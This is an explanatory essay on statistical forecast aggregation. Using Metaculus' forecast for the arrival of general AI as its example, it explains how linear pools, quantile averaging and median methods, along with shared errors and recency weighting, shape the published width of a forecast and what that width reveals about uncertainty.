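# What the Width of Aggregated AI Forecasts Says About Uncertainty

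## What the width of a community forecast measures

On 30 October 2025, Metaculus, an online platform that combines forecasts from the public, put the arrival of the first general AI system at June 2033. The middle half of the combined forecast, from about 1,800 people, ran from October 2028 to June 2045. These figures appeared beside a related question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

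A community forecast is a single distribution or probability computed from many people's answers to the same question. Platforms and expert panels publish them for inflation, elections and epidemics, and also for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can handle most of the intellectual work people do. Because the name is loose, every forecast needs its own definition, and this Metaculus question defines a general AI system as a single system that passes a fixed set of tests. Readers tend to take the central date as the crowd's best guess and the range around it as the measure of how uncertain the matter is. Reading the range that way is risky because its width, 17 years or a little under, could reflect doubt in each forecaster's mind, disagreement between forecasters who each felt fairly sure, or a mix of the two.

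### How to read the curve

A forecast distribution divides 100 percent of probability among the possible outcomes. Someone waiting for a parcel might put 70 percent on Tuesday, 25 on Wednesday and 5 on any later day. For an event that may be decades off, forecasters draw a smooth curve over dates. On Metaculus, they do this by dragging sliders. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes each person's curve as a weighted mix of up to five bell-shaped "logistic" curves.

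The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them, as Metaculus' *FAQ* explains. Adding up that area from the left gives the cumulative distribution, which is the probability that the event happens before each date. Published forecasts mostly use three points on this distribution. The median is the date at which it reaches 50 percent, and the lower and upper quartiles, or 25th and 75th percentiles, are the dates at which it reaches 25 and 75 percent. The distance between the quartiles is the interquartile range, or simply the width.

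In October 2025, the combined forecast put a quarter of its probability before October 2028 and another quarter after June 2045. The range between these quartiles was lopsided, with the median less than five years after the lower quartile and twelve years before the upper one. Half of the probability lies outside this range, so if such forecasts are well calibrated, the true answer should fall outside it about as often as inside.

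The width also leaves out the far ends of the curve. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.7 percent of the probability beyond 25 December 2199, the last date on the scale. Forecasters could have moved another 10 percent of the probability there from the 2050s and 2060s without changing either quartile.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 70 percent of the things she gives a 70 percent chance come true. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, regardless of its accuracy. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a bold guess is sharp and a vague forecast is seldom badly wrong. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes the aim as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

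One way to check calibration is to find the cumulative probability that each forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch in the middle, the forecast distributions were too wide, and if they pile up near 0 and 1, the distributions were too narrow.

In one of their examples, an outcome varies around a centre with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and the centre varies from case to case, also with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows the centre each time gives a bell curve around it with variance 1. Another, who knows only the long-run pattern, gives the same bell curve every time, with variance 2. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the better-informed forecaster's interquartile range is about 1.35 units and the other's is about 1.91, roughly 40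 percent wider. The width of a good forecast therefore depends on what the forecaster knows, and two honest people can give quite different widths for the same event.

Calibration, though, is measured over many forecasts. AGI will arrive at most once, so whether the date falls inside the October 2025 range would be little evidence of whether 17 years was the right width.

### Doubt, disagreement and the combined curve

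People use "uncertainty" for at least three quantities in a community forecast. Individual uncertainty is how spread out one forecaster's own distribution is. Disagreement is how far apart the forecasters' central estimates are. The third quantity, the width of the combined curve, depends on both and generally equals neither.

Economists ran into the confusion between agreement and uncertainty decades ago, because many of their surveys asked for a single number. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) defined consensus as the degree of agreement among single-number forecasts, and uncertainty as the spread of the corresponding probability distributions. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston warned that the dispersion of single-number forecasts "may measure conformity but not necessarily uncertainty". Forecasters might all give the same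 number and still be very uncertain about it.

Surveys that collect whole distributions have a version of the same problem. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 60 banks, research institutes and similar bodies assign probabilities each quarter to ranges of future inflation. An analyst can average the variances of the individual distributions, or average the distributions first and take the variance of the result, which is larger by exactly the amount of disagreement among forecasters. Individual uncertainty made up about 73 percent of the total in that survey, but an analyst could not have calculated that share from the averaged distribution alone. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this split between individual uncertainty and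 disagreement to other measures of spread.

Averaging can also distort the shape of the curve. Vansteenberghe shows that when two forecasters both report distributions with a long upper tail, their disagreement about the centre can give the average a long lower tail. The long stretch from 2033 to 2045 in the Metaculus forecast may therefore not match the shape of any one person's belief.

Crowds with very different beliefs can produce the same combined curve. In an invented example, ten people forecast the year of some event, and a platform averages their probabilities for each year. In one crowd, each person is certain of a different year from 2028 to 2037. In another, all ten people put 10 percent on each of those years. The average is 10 percent for each year in both crowds.

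| | Ten certain people | Ten unsure people |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each person's forecast | 0 years | 5 years |
| Central estimates | ten different years | all the same |
| Combined curve | 10 percent on each year | 10 percent on each year |
| Width of the combined curve | 5 years | 5 years |

The ten certain people each name a different date, so at least nine of them are wrong, and some might learn a lot by comparing their reasons. The ten unsure people already agree, so comparing forecasts wouldn't help them, and they need new evidence from outside the group. The match between the two curves also depends on how the forecasts are combined. A platform that averaged the dates instead of the probabilities would give the certain group a single date halfway through the range, with no width.

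A reader cannot tell which of these crowds the 1,800 people in the real forecast of October 2025 resembled more. Metaculus has everyone's curve, but the table under the graph shows visitors only their own median and quartiles next to the community's.

### The error that a crowd shares

A crowd can also share a bias. Metaculus explains that combined forecasts often beat individual ones because personal biases tend to balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". This condition matters more as the crowd grows.

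Suppose each forecaster's error about a date has two parts. One is personal, typically about 10 years, and makes some people's dates too early and others' too late. The other is a common error, typically about 5 years, which is the same for everybody because it comes from something they all believe. Averaging ten people's dates leaves a typical error of √(5² + 10²/10), or about 5.9 years. Averaging 1,800 people's dates leaves 5.0 years, and a larger crowd won't get below that. The scatter of the dates stays at about 10 years whether the common error is 5 years or 50, so the common error can't be estimated from how much the forecasters disagree.

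The combined curve can account for a shared error only if individual forecasters have widened their own curves in case the prevailing view is wrong. The event later shows whether they widened them enough. Between 2021 and 2023, the average year-ahead inflation forecast in the European survey peaked at 5.1 percent, while euro area inflation peaked at 10.6 percent. Those forecasters were professionals with decades of monthly inflation data. People who forecast AGI have no comparable data, and many of them read the same papers and company announcements.

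### Lack of knowledge and chance

Statisticians also classify uncertainty by its source. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) separates aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and concerns things nobody can know yet, from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that better information could reduce. Uncertainty about a coin is aleatory before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed under somebody's hand. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, so the number alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is involved.

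The coin also shows that the boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty moves with what the observer knows. According to van der Bles and colleagues, knowing that the coin started heads-up raises the probability of heads to about 51 percent, a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20 percent of the time, and a trickster's coin may have two heads. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, a 2025 paper on language models, argues that for someone who knew the coin's full physical state, much of what had looked like chance would turn out to have been ignorance. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept this and call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not.

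Some theorists would drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The US National Academies quoted a committee on earthquake hazards that attributed to the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Morris DeGroot the view that all uncertainty stems from lack of knowledge. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that machine-learning researchers use each term for several incompatible quantities, and said they prefer to start from a decision and ask how far additional data would reduce its expected loss.

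Chance and missing knowledge are harder to separate for the arrival of AGI than for a coin toss. An analyst can toss a coin a thousand times and see how much variation remains after modelling every known influence. AGI has no such series of trials, and there is no agreed model of how it will come about. The influences that Metaculus users had proposed by October 2025 for the "weakly general" question included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and long-term contracts for computing power. Some of the contracts may already exist, so uncertainty about their contents is a lack of knowledge. A war seems a matter of chance because it depends on decisions that nobody has taken yet, but a few officials may know a great deal about how those decisions will go. Whether present methods can reach general AI at all is presumably a fixed fact that nobody has established.

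A curve over dates combines all of these sources of uncertainty, and its 17-year width doesn't show how much each one contributes. Some of the width might shrink after a month of good research, and some might remain until the event happens.

The curve leaves out a third kind of uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in modelling, lists "ontological" uncertainty alongside the other two, meaning doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories. A forecaster could feel sure of the year in which a system will pass Metaculus' tests, and so give a narrow curve, while having no idea whether passing them amounts to general intelligence.

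### Curves, survey summaries and yes-or-no questions

Published AI forecasts can give ranges that look alike but measure different things. On a platform such as Metaculus, the range consists of the quartiles of the combined curve. Some surveys instead average the widths of individual forecasts. Vansteenberghe, for instance, computes every statistic separately from each forecaster's distribution, then averages the results. By this method, the ten certain people would have an average width of zero and the ten unsure people an average width of five years. Other surveys report how far apart the respondents' central estimates are, and on that measure the certain people would have the larger width.

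On yes-or-no questions, the spread of a community forecast measures only disagreement between forecasters, because a single probability has no quartiles of its own. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters give an event 80, 60 and 20 percent, and the community forecast is their median, 60. Part of the distance from 20 to 80 may be habit. In the discussion of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant reported that Metaculus users strongly favour multiples of five. Metaculus listings seldom show the spread. One from mid-2026 gave quartiles for the date of the first general AI system, but no range for the 87 percent chance that a for-profit corporation would house the group that develops the first AGI.

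Every forecast curve over dates also gives a yes-or-no forecast for each date, because the cumulative probability at that date is the probability that the event happens before it. If asked whether their event will happen before 2033, five of the ten certain people would answer 100 percent and five would answer zero, while all ten unsure people would answer 50 percent. The average is 50 percent in both groups, but anyone who could see the individual answers could tell which group gave them.

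## How combining forecasts changes the width

In the example of the ten certain people, the platform used a linear pool, which averages the cumulative probabilities that people gave for each date. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates that people gave for each percentile. Yu, Taylor and Meng call these vertical and horizontal averaging in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, because those are the directions of averaging on a graph with dates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side. The choice of method can easily change the width by a factor of four for the same set of individual forecasts.

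### The variance of a linear pool

To draw a date at random from a linear pool, one can pick a forecaster at random and then draw a date from her distribution. Call the date X, the mean of her distribution mᵢ and its variance vᵢ, and let m be the average of all the forecasters' means, which is also the mean of the pool. The distance from X to m splits into two steps, one from X to her own mean and one from her mean to the crowd's:

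X − m = (X − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each step plus a cross term, 2(X − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m). For any one forecaster the cross term averages to zero, because X − mᵢ does. Averaging the rest over all forecasters leaves

variance of the pool = average of vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − m)²

The first term is individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement. The 73 percent share that Vansteenberghe found in the European survey is based on this identity. The identity also holds when forecasters are weighted unequally, provided the same weights go into m and both averages. Since disagreement is never negative, the variance of a linear pool is never smaller than the average variance of its members. Wu and Griffin (2026) point out in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that people usually combine forecasts because they are diverse, but that diversity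 also increases the pool's spread.

Variance is only one measure of spread. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Fabian Krüger generalises the variance identity using scoring rules, which are formulas that penalise a forecast distribution according to the outcome. He defines the entropy of a forecast as the penalty a forecaster should expect if she believes her own forecast. Under the squared-error rule, entropy is the variance. Krüger shows that the entropy of a linear pool equals the average entropy of its members plus a disagreement term. For a large family of rules called kernel scores, that term is a weighted sum over all pairs of forecasters.

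The best-known kernel score for whole distributions is the continuous ranked probability score. Its entropy is half the average distance between two dates drawn independently from the same forecast. The score captures more kinds of disagreement than variance does. If two people both centre their forecasts on 2040, one with a standard deviation of 2 years and the other with 15, their disagreement is zero under the variance identity but positive under the ranked probability score.

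No such identity exists for the interquartile range, the width that platforms publish. Suppose one forecaster puts 30 percent on 2030 and 70 percent on 2040, and another puts 70 percent on 2040 and 30 percent on 2050. Each has quartiles ten years apart. Their linear pool has 15 percent on 2030, 70 percent on 2040 and 15 percent on 2050, so both of its quartiles fall on 2040 and its interquartile range is zero. The variance rises from 21 for each forecaster to 30 for the pool, as the identity requires. A case this extreme requires lumpy forecasts. Disagreement between smooth curves normally widens the interquartile range, but how much depends on their shapes.

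### Two camps sixteen years apart

Suppose half of a 100-person crowd centre their forecasts on 2030 and half on 2046, and everyone gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average individual variance is 3² = 9. Every mean lies 8 years from the crowd's mean of 2038, so disagreement adds 8² = 64. The linear pool therefore has a variance of 73 and a standard deviation of about 8.5 years. Its two peaks are at about 2030 and 2046, which are also its quartiles. Its median is 2038, although only about 2 percent of its probability lies between 2036 and 2040.

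Quantile averaging gives a very different result, a single bell curve around 2038 with a standard deviation of 3. The early camp's 25th percentile is about 2028 and the late camp's about 2044, which average to 2036, and the 75th percentiles average to 2040. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, explain that when all the individual curves have the same basic shape, the combined curve keeps that shape, and its centre and standard deviation are the averages of the individual ones. In this example, the curve puts half of its probability between 2036 and 2040, a period to which every person in the crowd gave about 2 percent. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) shows that the quantile average always has the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance.

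Suppose that, instead of two camps, there are 100 people who all centre on 2038 and all give a standard deviation of 8.5 years. The linear pool again has a variance of 73, this time with no disagreement. This pool has one peak and puts about 18 percent of its probability between 2036 and 2040, so a reader who saw the whole curve could tell the two crowds apart, but only because the camps are so far from each other. If the forecasters' centres instead followed a bell curve around 2038 with a standard deviation of 8 years, and each person still gave a standard deviation of 3, the linear pool would be exactly the same bell curve as the one from the crowd that agrees on 2038.

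Which average is better depends on why the forecasts differ. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, reviewed both methods for epidemic forecasting, where modelling teams often have to combine projections that can't be checked against later data. They argue for a linear pool when each forecast describes a possible future, because the differences between forecasts are then part of the uncertainty. They favour quantile averaging when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, because the differences are then like sampling error and should cancel out.

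The early camp may believe that present methods will scale to general AI, while the late camp believes that somebody must first invent something new. In that case one camp is right, and a forecast of 2038 would be correct only if both were wrong. Or everyone may hold much the same view and differ only in how they turn it into numbers, in which case 2038 is sensible. Schulz and Lerch had a clear case of the second kind. They combined neural networks that forecast wind gusts and differed only in their random starting points and the random order of training, and a version of quantile averaging did better than the linear pool. The reasons human forecasters disagree are seldom so clear, and a table of percentiles doesn't show them.

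### The median of each percentile

Panels often use a third method, which is to collect everyone's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and publish the median of each. For the evenly split crowd, the two middle answers for the 25th percentile are 2028 and 2044, and the median is usually taken as the halfway point, 2036, which is the same result as quantile averaging. But if one person moves from the late camp to the early one, the middle answers all come from the early camp, and the published forecast jumps to 2030.

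| Crowd | Quartiles of the linear pool | Quartiles from quantile averaging | Median of each quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people centred on 2030, 50 on 2046 | 2030 to 2046 | 2036 to 2040 | 2036 to 2040 |
| 51 people centred on 2030, 49 on 2046 | 2030 to 2046 | 2036 to 2040 | 2028 to 2032 |
| 100 people centred on 2038, standard deviation 8.5 | 2032 to 2044 | 2032 to 2044 | 2032 to 2044 |

In the second row, the median doesn't reflect the 49 people who expect a date 16 years later. This is the drawback of its best-known advantage, that a few absurd answers can't move it. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme way of trimming outlying forecasts, since it discards everything except the centre.

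Taking the median of each percentile separately can also mix different people's answers. Suppose three forecasters give quartile ranges of 2028 to 2030, 2032 to 2060, and 2035 to 2040. The median lower quartile is 2032, from the second forecaster, and the median upper quartile is 2040, from the third. The published range is 8 years wide, although the forecasters' own ranges were 2, 28 and 5 years wide.

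Some platforms take the median probability at each date, which usually gives the same curve as taking the median of each percentile. If more than half of the people put their 25th percentile after 2035, then more than half give the event less than a 25 percent chance of happening by 2035, so both medians fall on the same side of that point. An exact tie is an exception. With 50 people in each camp, the median at every date is the average of the two middle probabilities, which reproduces the linear pool and its 16-year width. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that median probabilities are better calibrated than average probabilities when experts are independent and well calibrated. This is because the linear pool has a flaw that appears when its members are good forecasters.

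### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide whenever the forecasts differ. Their proof uses the calibration check described earlier, in which a calibrated forecaster's cumulative probabilities for the actual outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 and so have a variance of 1/12.

For each outcome, the pool's number is the average of its members' numbers. If the outcome fell at 0.9 on one member's curve and at 0.3 on the other's, it fell at 0.6 on the pool's. A calibrated member's numbers have a variance of 1/12. Averaging calibrated members' numbers reduces this variance unless the numbers always move together, which happens only when the members give the same forecast. When their forecasts differ, the pool's numbers therefore bunch in the middle, which means the pool is too wide.

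Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, calculated how much the linear pool overstates uncertainty. In a simple version of their example, the outcome is the sum of three independent influences, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the first influence, another sees only the second, and nobody sees the third. Each correctly reports a variance of 2 for the two influences she can't see. The variance between their central estimates averages 0.5, so the linear pool has an average variance of 2.5. Yet the average of their central estimates has an expected squared error of only 1.5.

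Disagreement widens this gap in two ways. It adds 0.5 to the pool's variance, and it takes 0.5 off the pool's squared error because the two forecasters' mistakes partly cancel. Knüppel and Krüger show that when the members' own variances are right on average, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. Krüger's later paper extends the result to all kernel scores.

Quantile averaging gives a variance of 2 here, which is closer to 1.5 but still too large. Krüger proves that quantile averages of calibrated forecasts are generally not calibrated either. In his example with three forecasters, the expected variance is about 4.17 for the linear pool and 3.5 for the quantile average, while the actual squared error is 2.83.

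Someone who knew what both forecasters know would have a variance of only 1. Averaging their curves doesn't produce that forecast, because it halves the two influences when they should be added. Gneiting and Ranjan note that combining the forecasters' information is the best strategy in theory, but that in practice people tend to share their forecasts without the information behind them.

A wide gap between the two forecasters is also no sign of a large error. The gap depends on the difference between the first two influences, while the forecasters' joint error depends on the sum, and the sum and difference are independent when the influences are bell-shaped with equal variances. Knüppel and Krüger extend this to larger crowds in which the estimates and outcome follow a joint bell curve, the estimates are unbiased and the weights are the best possible. Under those conditions, disagreement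 is uncorrelated with the squared error of the crowd's estimate. Some correlation can appear when the weights are poorly chosen, for instance when a very bad forecaster gets as much weight as a good one.

All of this assumes that the members' own widths are right. If members are overconfident, their narrowness can offset the pool's excess width. If both forecasters in the example reported a variance of 1 when the correct figure is 2, their pool would have an average variance of 1.5, which matches its actual error. If they reported 0.5, the pool's average variance would be 1, which is too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan observe that individual forecasts are often too narrow in practice, and offer this as a reason linear pools have done well.

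A reader can sometimes detect overconfidence before the outcome is known. For any outcome, the average squared error of the individual estimates equals the squared error of their mean plus the disagreement, so it can't be smaller than the disagreement. In the two-camp crowd the disagreement is 64, so the forecasters' root-mean-square error will be at least 8 years whenever the event happens, though each reported a standard deviation of 3.

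Tests on real forecasts have given conflicting results, and overconfidence probably explains part of the difference. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* used growth and inflation forecasts from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that quantile averages beat linear pools both where the pools were too wide and where they were too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts gave their judgements as percentiles. At the 5 percent level, he could reject the statistical accuracy of quantile averages in 28 studies and of equally weighted linear pools in two.

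Cooke's result is what we would expect if most of his experts gave ranges that were far too narrow, because quantile averaging keeps such ranges narrow and a linear pool widens them. The two studies also scored forecasts differently, as Cooke's test of accuracy gives no credit for sharpness, and the quantile averages were sharper. Yu and colleagues found that, on forecasts of Covid deaths, one method could do better in the tails of the distribution and the other in the middle.

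### What a larger crowd adds

In 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a competition. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the median guess was within nine pounds of the true weight. Adding more people makes the estimate of the crowd's median more precise, but it has almost no effect on the width of a linear pool, so a pooled forecast from 1,800 people can still be wide.

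Suppose the central dates of a large population of forecasters follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and each forecaster reports a standard deviation of 5 years. If n of them answer at random, the median of their central dates has a sampling error, or typical distance from the population's median, of about 1.25 × 10/√n years. Quadrupling n halves this error. The expected variance of the linear pool is 5² + 10² × (1 − 1/n). The last factor appears because a small group scatters slightly less around its own mean than around the population's. As n grows, the pool's standard deviation rises and levels off at √125, or about 11.2 years.

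The sampling error also leaves out any error common to the whole population. The next table adds the common error of 5 years from the earlier example.

| Number of forecasters | Sampling error of the crowd's median | Typical error of the crowd's median against the truth | Standard deviation of the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 years | 5.6 years | 11.0 years |
| 100 | 1.25 years | 5.2 years | 11.1 years |
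| 1,800 | 0.3 years | 5.0 years | 11.2 years |

With 1,800 people, the sampling error of the crowd's median is a few months, the median's typical error is five years, and the pool's standard deviation is eleven years. Someone who calls a forecast "uncertain by" some number of years could mean any of these. The sampling error is larger than the headcount implies when some people's forecasts count for more than others', as on Metaculus, which gives newer forecasts more weight.

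Economists and statisticians usually describe shared mistakes through the correlation between forecasters' errors. Suppose each person's error has a variance of σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average error comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n²:

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the average's error shrinks towards zero as more people join. With any positive correlation, it can't fall below ρσ², the variance for an average of 1/ρ independent forecasters. In the example, each person's error has a variance of 5² + 10² = 125, of which 25 is shared, so the correlation is 0.2. Averaging any number of such people is therefore no more accurate than averaging five independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is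 two.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) use a general model in which errors follow a joint bell curve, and show that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, treat a survey average as a portfolio in which each added forecaster reduces the risk of error a little less than the one before. They plot accuracy against crowd size for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and fit the equal-correlation model to the results. According to Krüger, they consider the model's assumptions plausible for such surveys.

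The gains in that survey are small. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found an average error of about 20 percent for the combined forecasts and 22 percent for a randomly chosen participant. A standard statistical model had an error of 31 percent, so the economists had useful knowledge, but most of it was shared. If root-mean-square errors shrank in the same proportion, the correlation between two economists' errors would be about 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain more generally that errors cancel when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, which rarely happens when forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

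### When the pooled width is the right width

If someone uses the mean of the linear pool as her estimate, the warranted variance is the expected squared error of that mean. Disagreement among the members widens the pool but reduces the error of its mean, so the pool's variance equals the warranted variance only if the members understate their own variances, on average, by exactly twice the disagreement.

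If all forecasters give the same calibrated forecast, the pool is identical to that forecast, so its width doesn't understate the uncertainty. Agreement alone doesn't make the pool calibrated, because forecasters who copy one another can all give the same miscalibrated forecast.

The condition also holds when one of the camps is right and nobody can tell which. If the event is equally likely to follow the 2030 curve or the 2046 curve, each camp's expected squared error is 9 when it is right and 265 when it is wrong, or 137 on average. Each camp reported a variance of 9, so the shortfall is 128, which is twice the disagreement of 64, and the linear pool's variance of 73 is correct. With more camps, the pool needs weights that match each camp's chance of being right. Weighting camps by their size works only if the number of people who hold a view is proportional to its probability, and views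 can gain followers for other reasons.

The remaining case is a balance between common error and scatter. In a very large crowd with equally correlated errors, only the common error is left in the crowd's mean. The pooled variance is correct when

variance of the common error = average individual variance + disagreement

For the crowd in the last table, the right-hand side is 25 + 100 = 125, which corresponds to a common error of about 11.2 years. The actual common error was 5 years, so the pool was more than twice as wide as it should have been, even though the individual forecasters were badly overconfident. If the common error were 20 years, the same answers would give a pool little more than half as wide as it should be. The condition also requires the common error to be larger than the scatter, so the correlation between any two people's errors must be more than one half. That seems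 plausible for forecasters who follow the same news. But as noted earlier, the size of the common error can't be determined from the forecasts.

Pooled widths are often acceptable where forecasters have a long record, perhaps because their errors are highly correlated. If the correlation in the US survey is around 0.8, disagreement is a small part of the pool's variance, and a linear pool of calibrated economists' forecasts would have a standard deviation only about a fifth too large. Krüger compared the spread of several linear pools with their actual errors for US inflation and four exchange rates. He could not reject a match in 12 of 18 tests. In the other six, the pools for the Canadian dollar and the British pound were too wide under all three weighting schemes he tried. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a width is right, since small samples can hide a moderate excess.

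A pooled forecast's width can be acceptable on average but wrong when a reader most needs it. One of Krüger's pools combined the US survey's inflation forecasts with those of a statistical model. In forecasts for the current quarter, disagreement between the two made up about 7 percent of the pool's expected score on average, but 52 percent in the second quarter of 2020. The economists in the survey had seen the start of the pandemic and correctly expected lower inflation, while the model used only data from earlier quarters. About half of the pooled spread in that quarter came from including the model's outdated forecast, and a reader who knew this would have taken the survey's narrower curve.

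Statisticians can correct a pool that is too wide or too narrow by widening or narrowing it to fit past results. Wu and Griffin update this correction over time because a pool's errors change with conditions. The gains are largest where the original forecasts were badly calibrated.

Similar corrections exist for forecasts of when something will happen. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) combined forecasts of the first hard freeze of the season at 103 places in Norway and nearby parts of Fennoscandia. They compared the linear pool with more flexible formulas that have three adjustable settings, which they estimated from earlier forecasts and outcomes. Each autumn adds new freeze dates to estimate from, but nobody can estimate such a correction for the first general AI system, which can arrive only once. The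 forecasters' own widths and the formula that combines them therefore determine the published width.

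## How Metaculus turns individual forecasts into one curve

For a question about a date, Metaculus averages the curves that its users have drawn. The community forecast is therefore a linear pool, and disagreement among users widens it. Metaculus weights newer forecasts so heavily that, in a crowd of 1,900 people, about 60 account for half of the total weight.

### Drawing a forecast

A forecaster on a date question starts with one bell-shaped logistic curve above a slider. The slider has three handles, a square for the median and two circles for the quartiles (McAndrew, Codi et al., 2022, *Chimeric forecasting*). Dragging the square moves the curve to earlier or later dates, and spreading the circles widens it. A forecaster who sees more than one way for the event to happen can press "add component" to get another curve, up to five in all, and set each one's weight. Someone who expects general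 AI around 2030 if present methods suffice, and around 2050 if they don't, could draw a peak at each date.

The probability that a forecaster gives to the event happening before a date x is then

F(x) = Σ πₖ / (1 + e^(−(x − μₖ)/sₖ))

where μₖ is the centre of component k, sₖ sets its spread, and πₖ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. With a single component, the quartiles lie about 1.1 × s on either side of the centre, so the positions of the handles fix the whole curve.

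Forecasters therefore choose the middle of their curve, and the formula fills in the tails. *Metaculus and medians*, a post about forecasts for the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, describes a user who enters a range of 743,000 to 15 million infections. The mean of that user's curve is nearly double the upper figure, and the post suggests that people who enter such ranges probably don't think much about this. The mean is so high because the question used a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the number. Metaculus staff choose the scale for each question. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* found that the logarithmic scale gave people's forecasts long upper tails that they may not have intended.

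Each question's scale also has a lower and an upper bound. If a bound is closed, forecasters must keep all their probability inside it, and if it is open, they can put some beyond it. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly. No booster had flown by the last date on the scale, 29 March 2022, so the answer was "later than that". The question about the first general AI system has an open upper bound, so forecasters could put 1.7 percent of their probability after 2199.

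Metaculus adds a flat layer with a height of 0.01 to every forecaster's curve so that no curve falls to zero within the range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the score for a date question uses the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the actual date, so a height of zero would give a score of minus infinity. If the range is scaled to a length of one, the added layer holds about 1 percent of the probability, which hardly moves the quartiles.

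### Which forecasts count, and for how much

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. As a rule of thumb, Metaculus says that on a question with N forecasters, it takes about √N new or updated forecasts to shift the aggregate substantially. This fits the formula, since with 1,900 forecasters √N is about 44, and the newest 44 forecasts hold about 40 percent of the weight.

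*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the same formula but numbers each person's forecasts separately. With that numbering, one person's hundredth forecast would count about 8,000 times as much as another person's first. According to Metaculus, however, frequent updating gives a person more weight only because it keeps their forecast recent.

New forecasts get more weight because older ones leave out recent news. *Kairosis* (2024) makes this point and proposes weighting forecasts by when the crowd's opinion last changed. Metaculus' formula ignores both such changes and a forecast's age. Once 200 people have made newer forecasts, a forecast gets the same discount whether it is a week or five years old. Old forecasts can therefore keep their influence for years on a quiet question, but may lose it in days on a busy one. Re-entering an unchanged forecast moves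 it to the end of the numbering and gives it the highest weight again.

### Averages for dates, medians for yes-or-no questions

In its general introduction, Metaculus describes the community forecast as a recency-weighted median of users' forecasts. This is accurate for yes-or-no questions, the subject of the forum post *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, which uses the same description. Readers who apply it to date questions would conclude that Metaculus takes the median of everyone's probabilities at each date. Under that method, a camp with slightly more than half of the weight could make the other camp disappear from the curve, as in the last section's example of 51 people against 49.

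Metaculus does something else for dates and quantities. Five of the authors of the mpox paper gave Metaculus as an affiliation, and their formula for the combined curve is

f(x) = Σ πₘ fₘ(x)

where fₘ is the curve that person m drew and πₘ is that person's weight. This is a linear pool. The authors note that the weights can depend on how recently people forecast, though they weighted everyone equally in their own study. They also state that yes-or-no questions work differently. In its explanation of question groups, Metaculus makes a similar distinction between "a median or a weighted aggregate".

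The headline figure for a date question is also called a median, but it is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, not the middle forecaster's answer. In the example from *Metaculus and medians*, 203 people had forecast the number of monkeypox infections, and the headline figure was about 248,000. The same averaged curve gave a 10 percent chance of at least 4.95 million infections, and *Metaculus and medians* calculates a mean of about 1.73 million from it.

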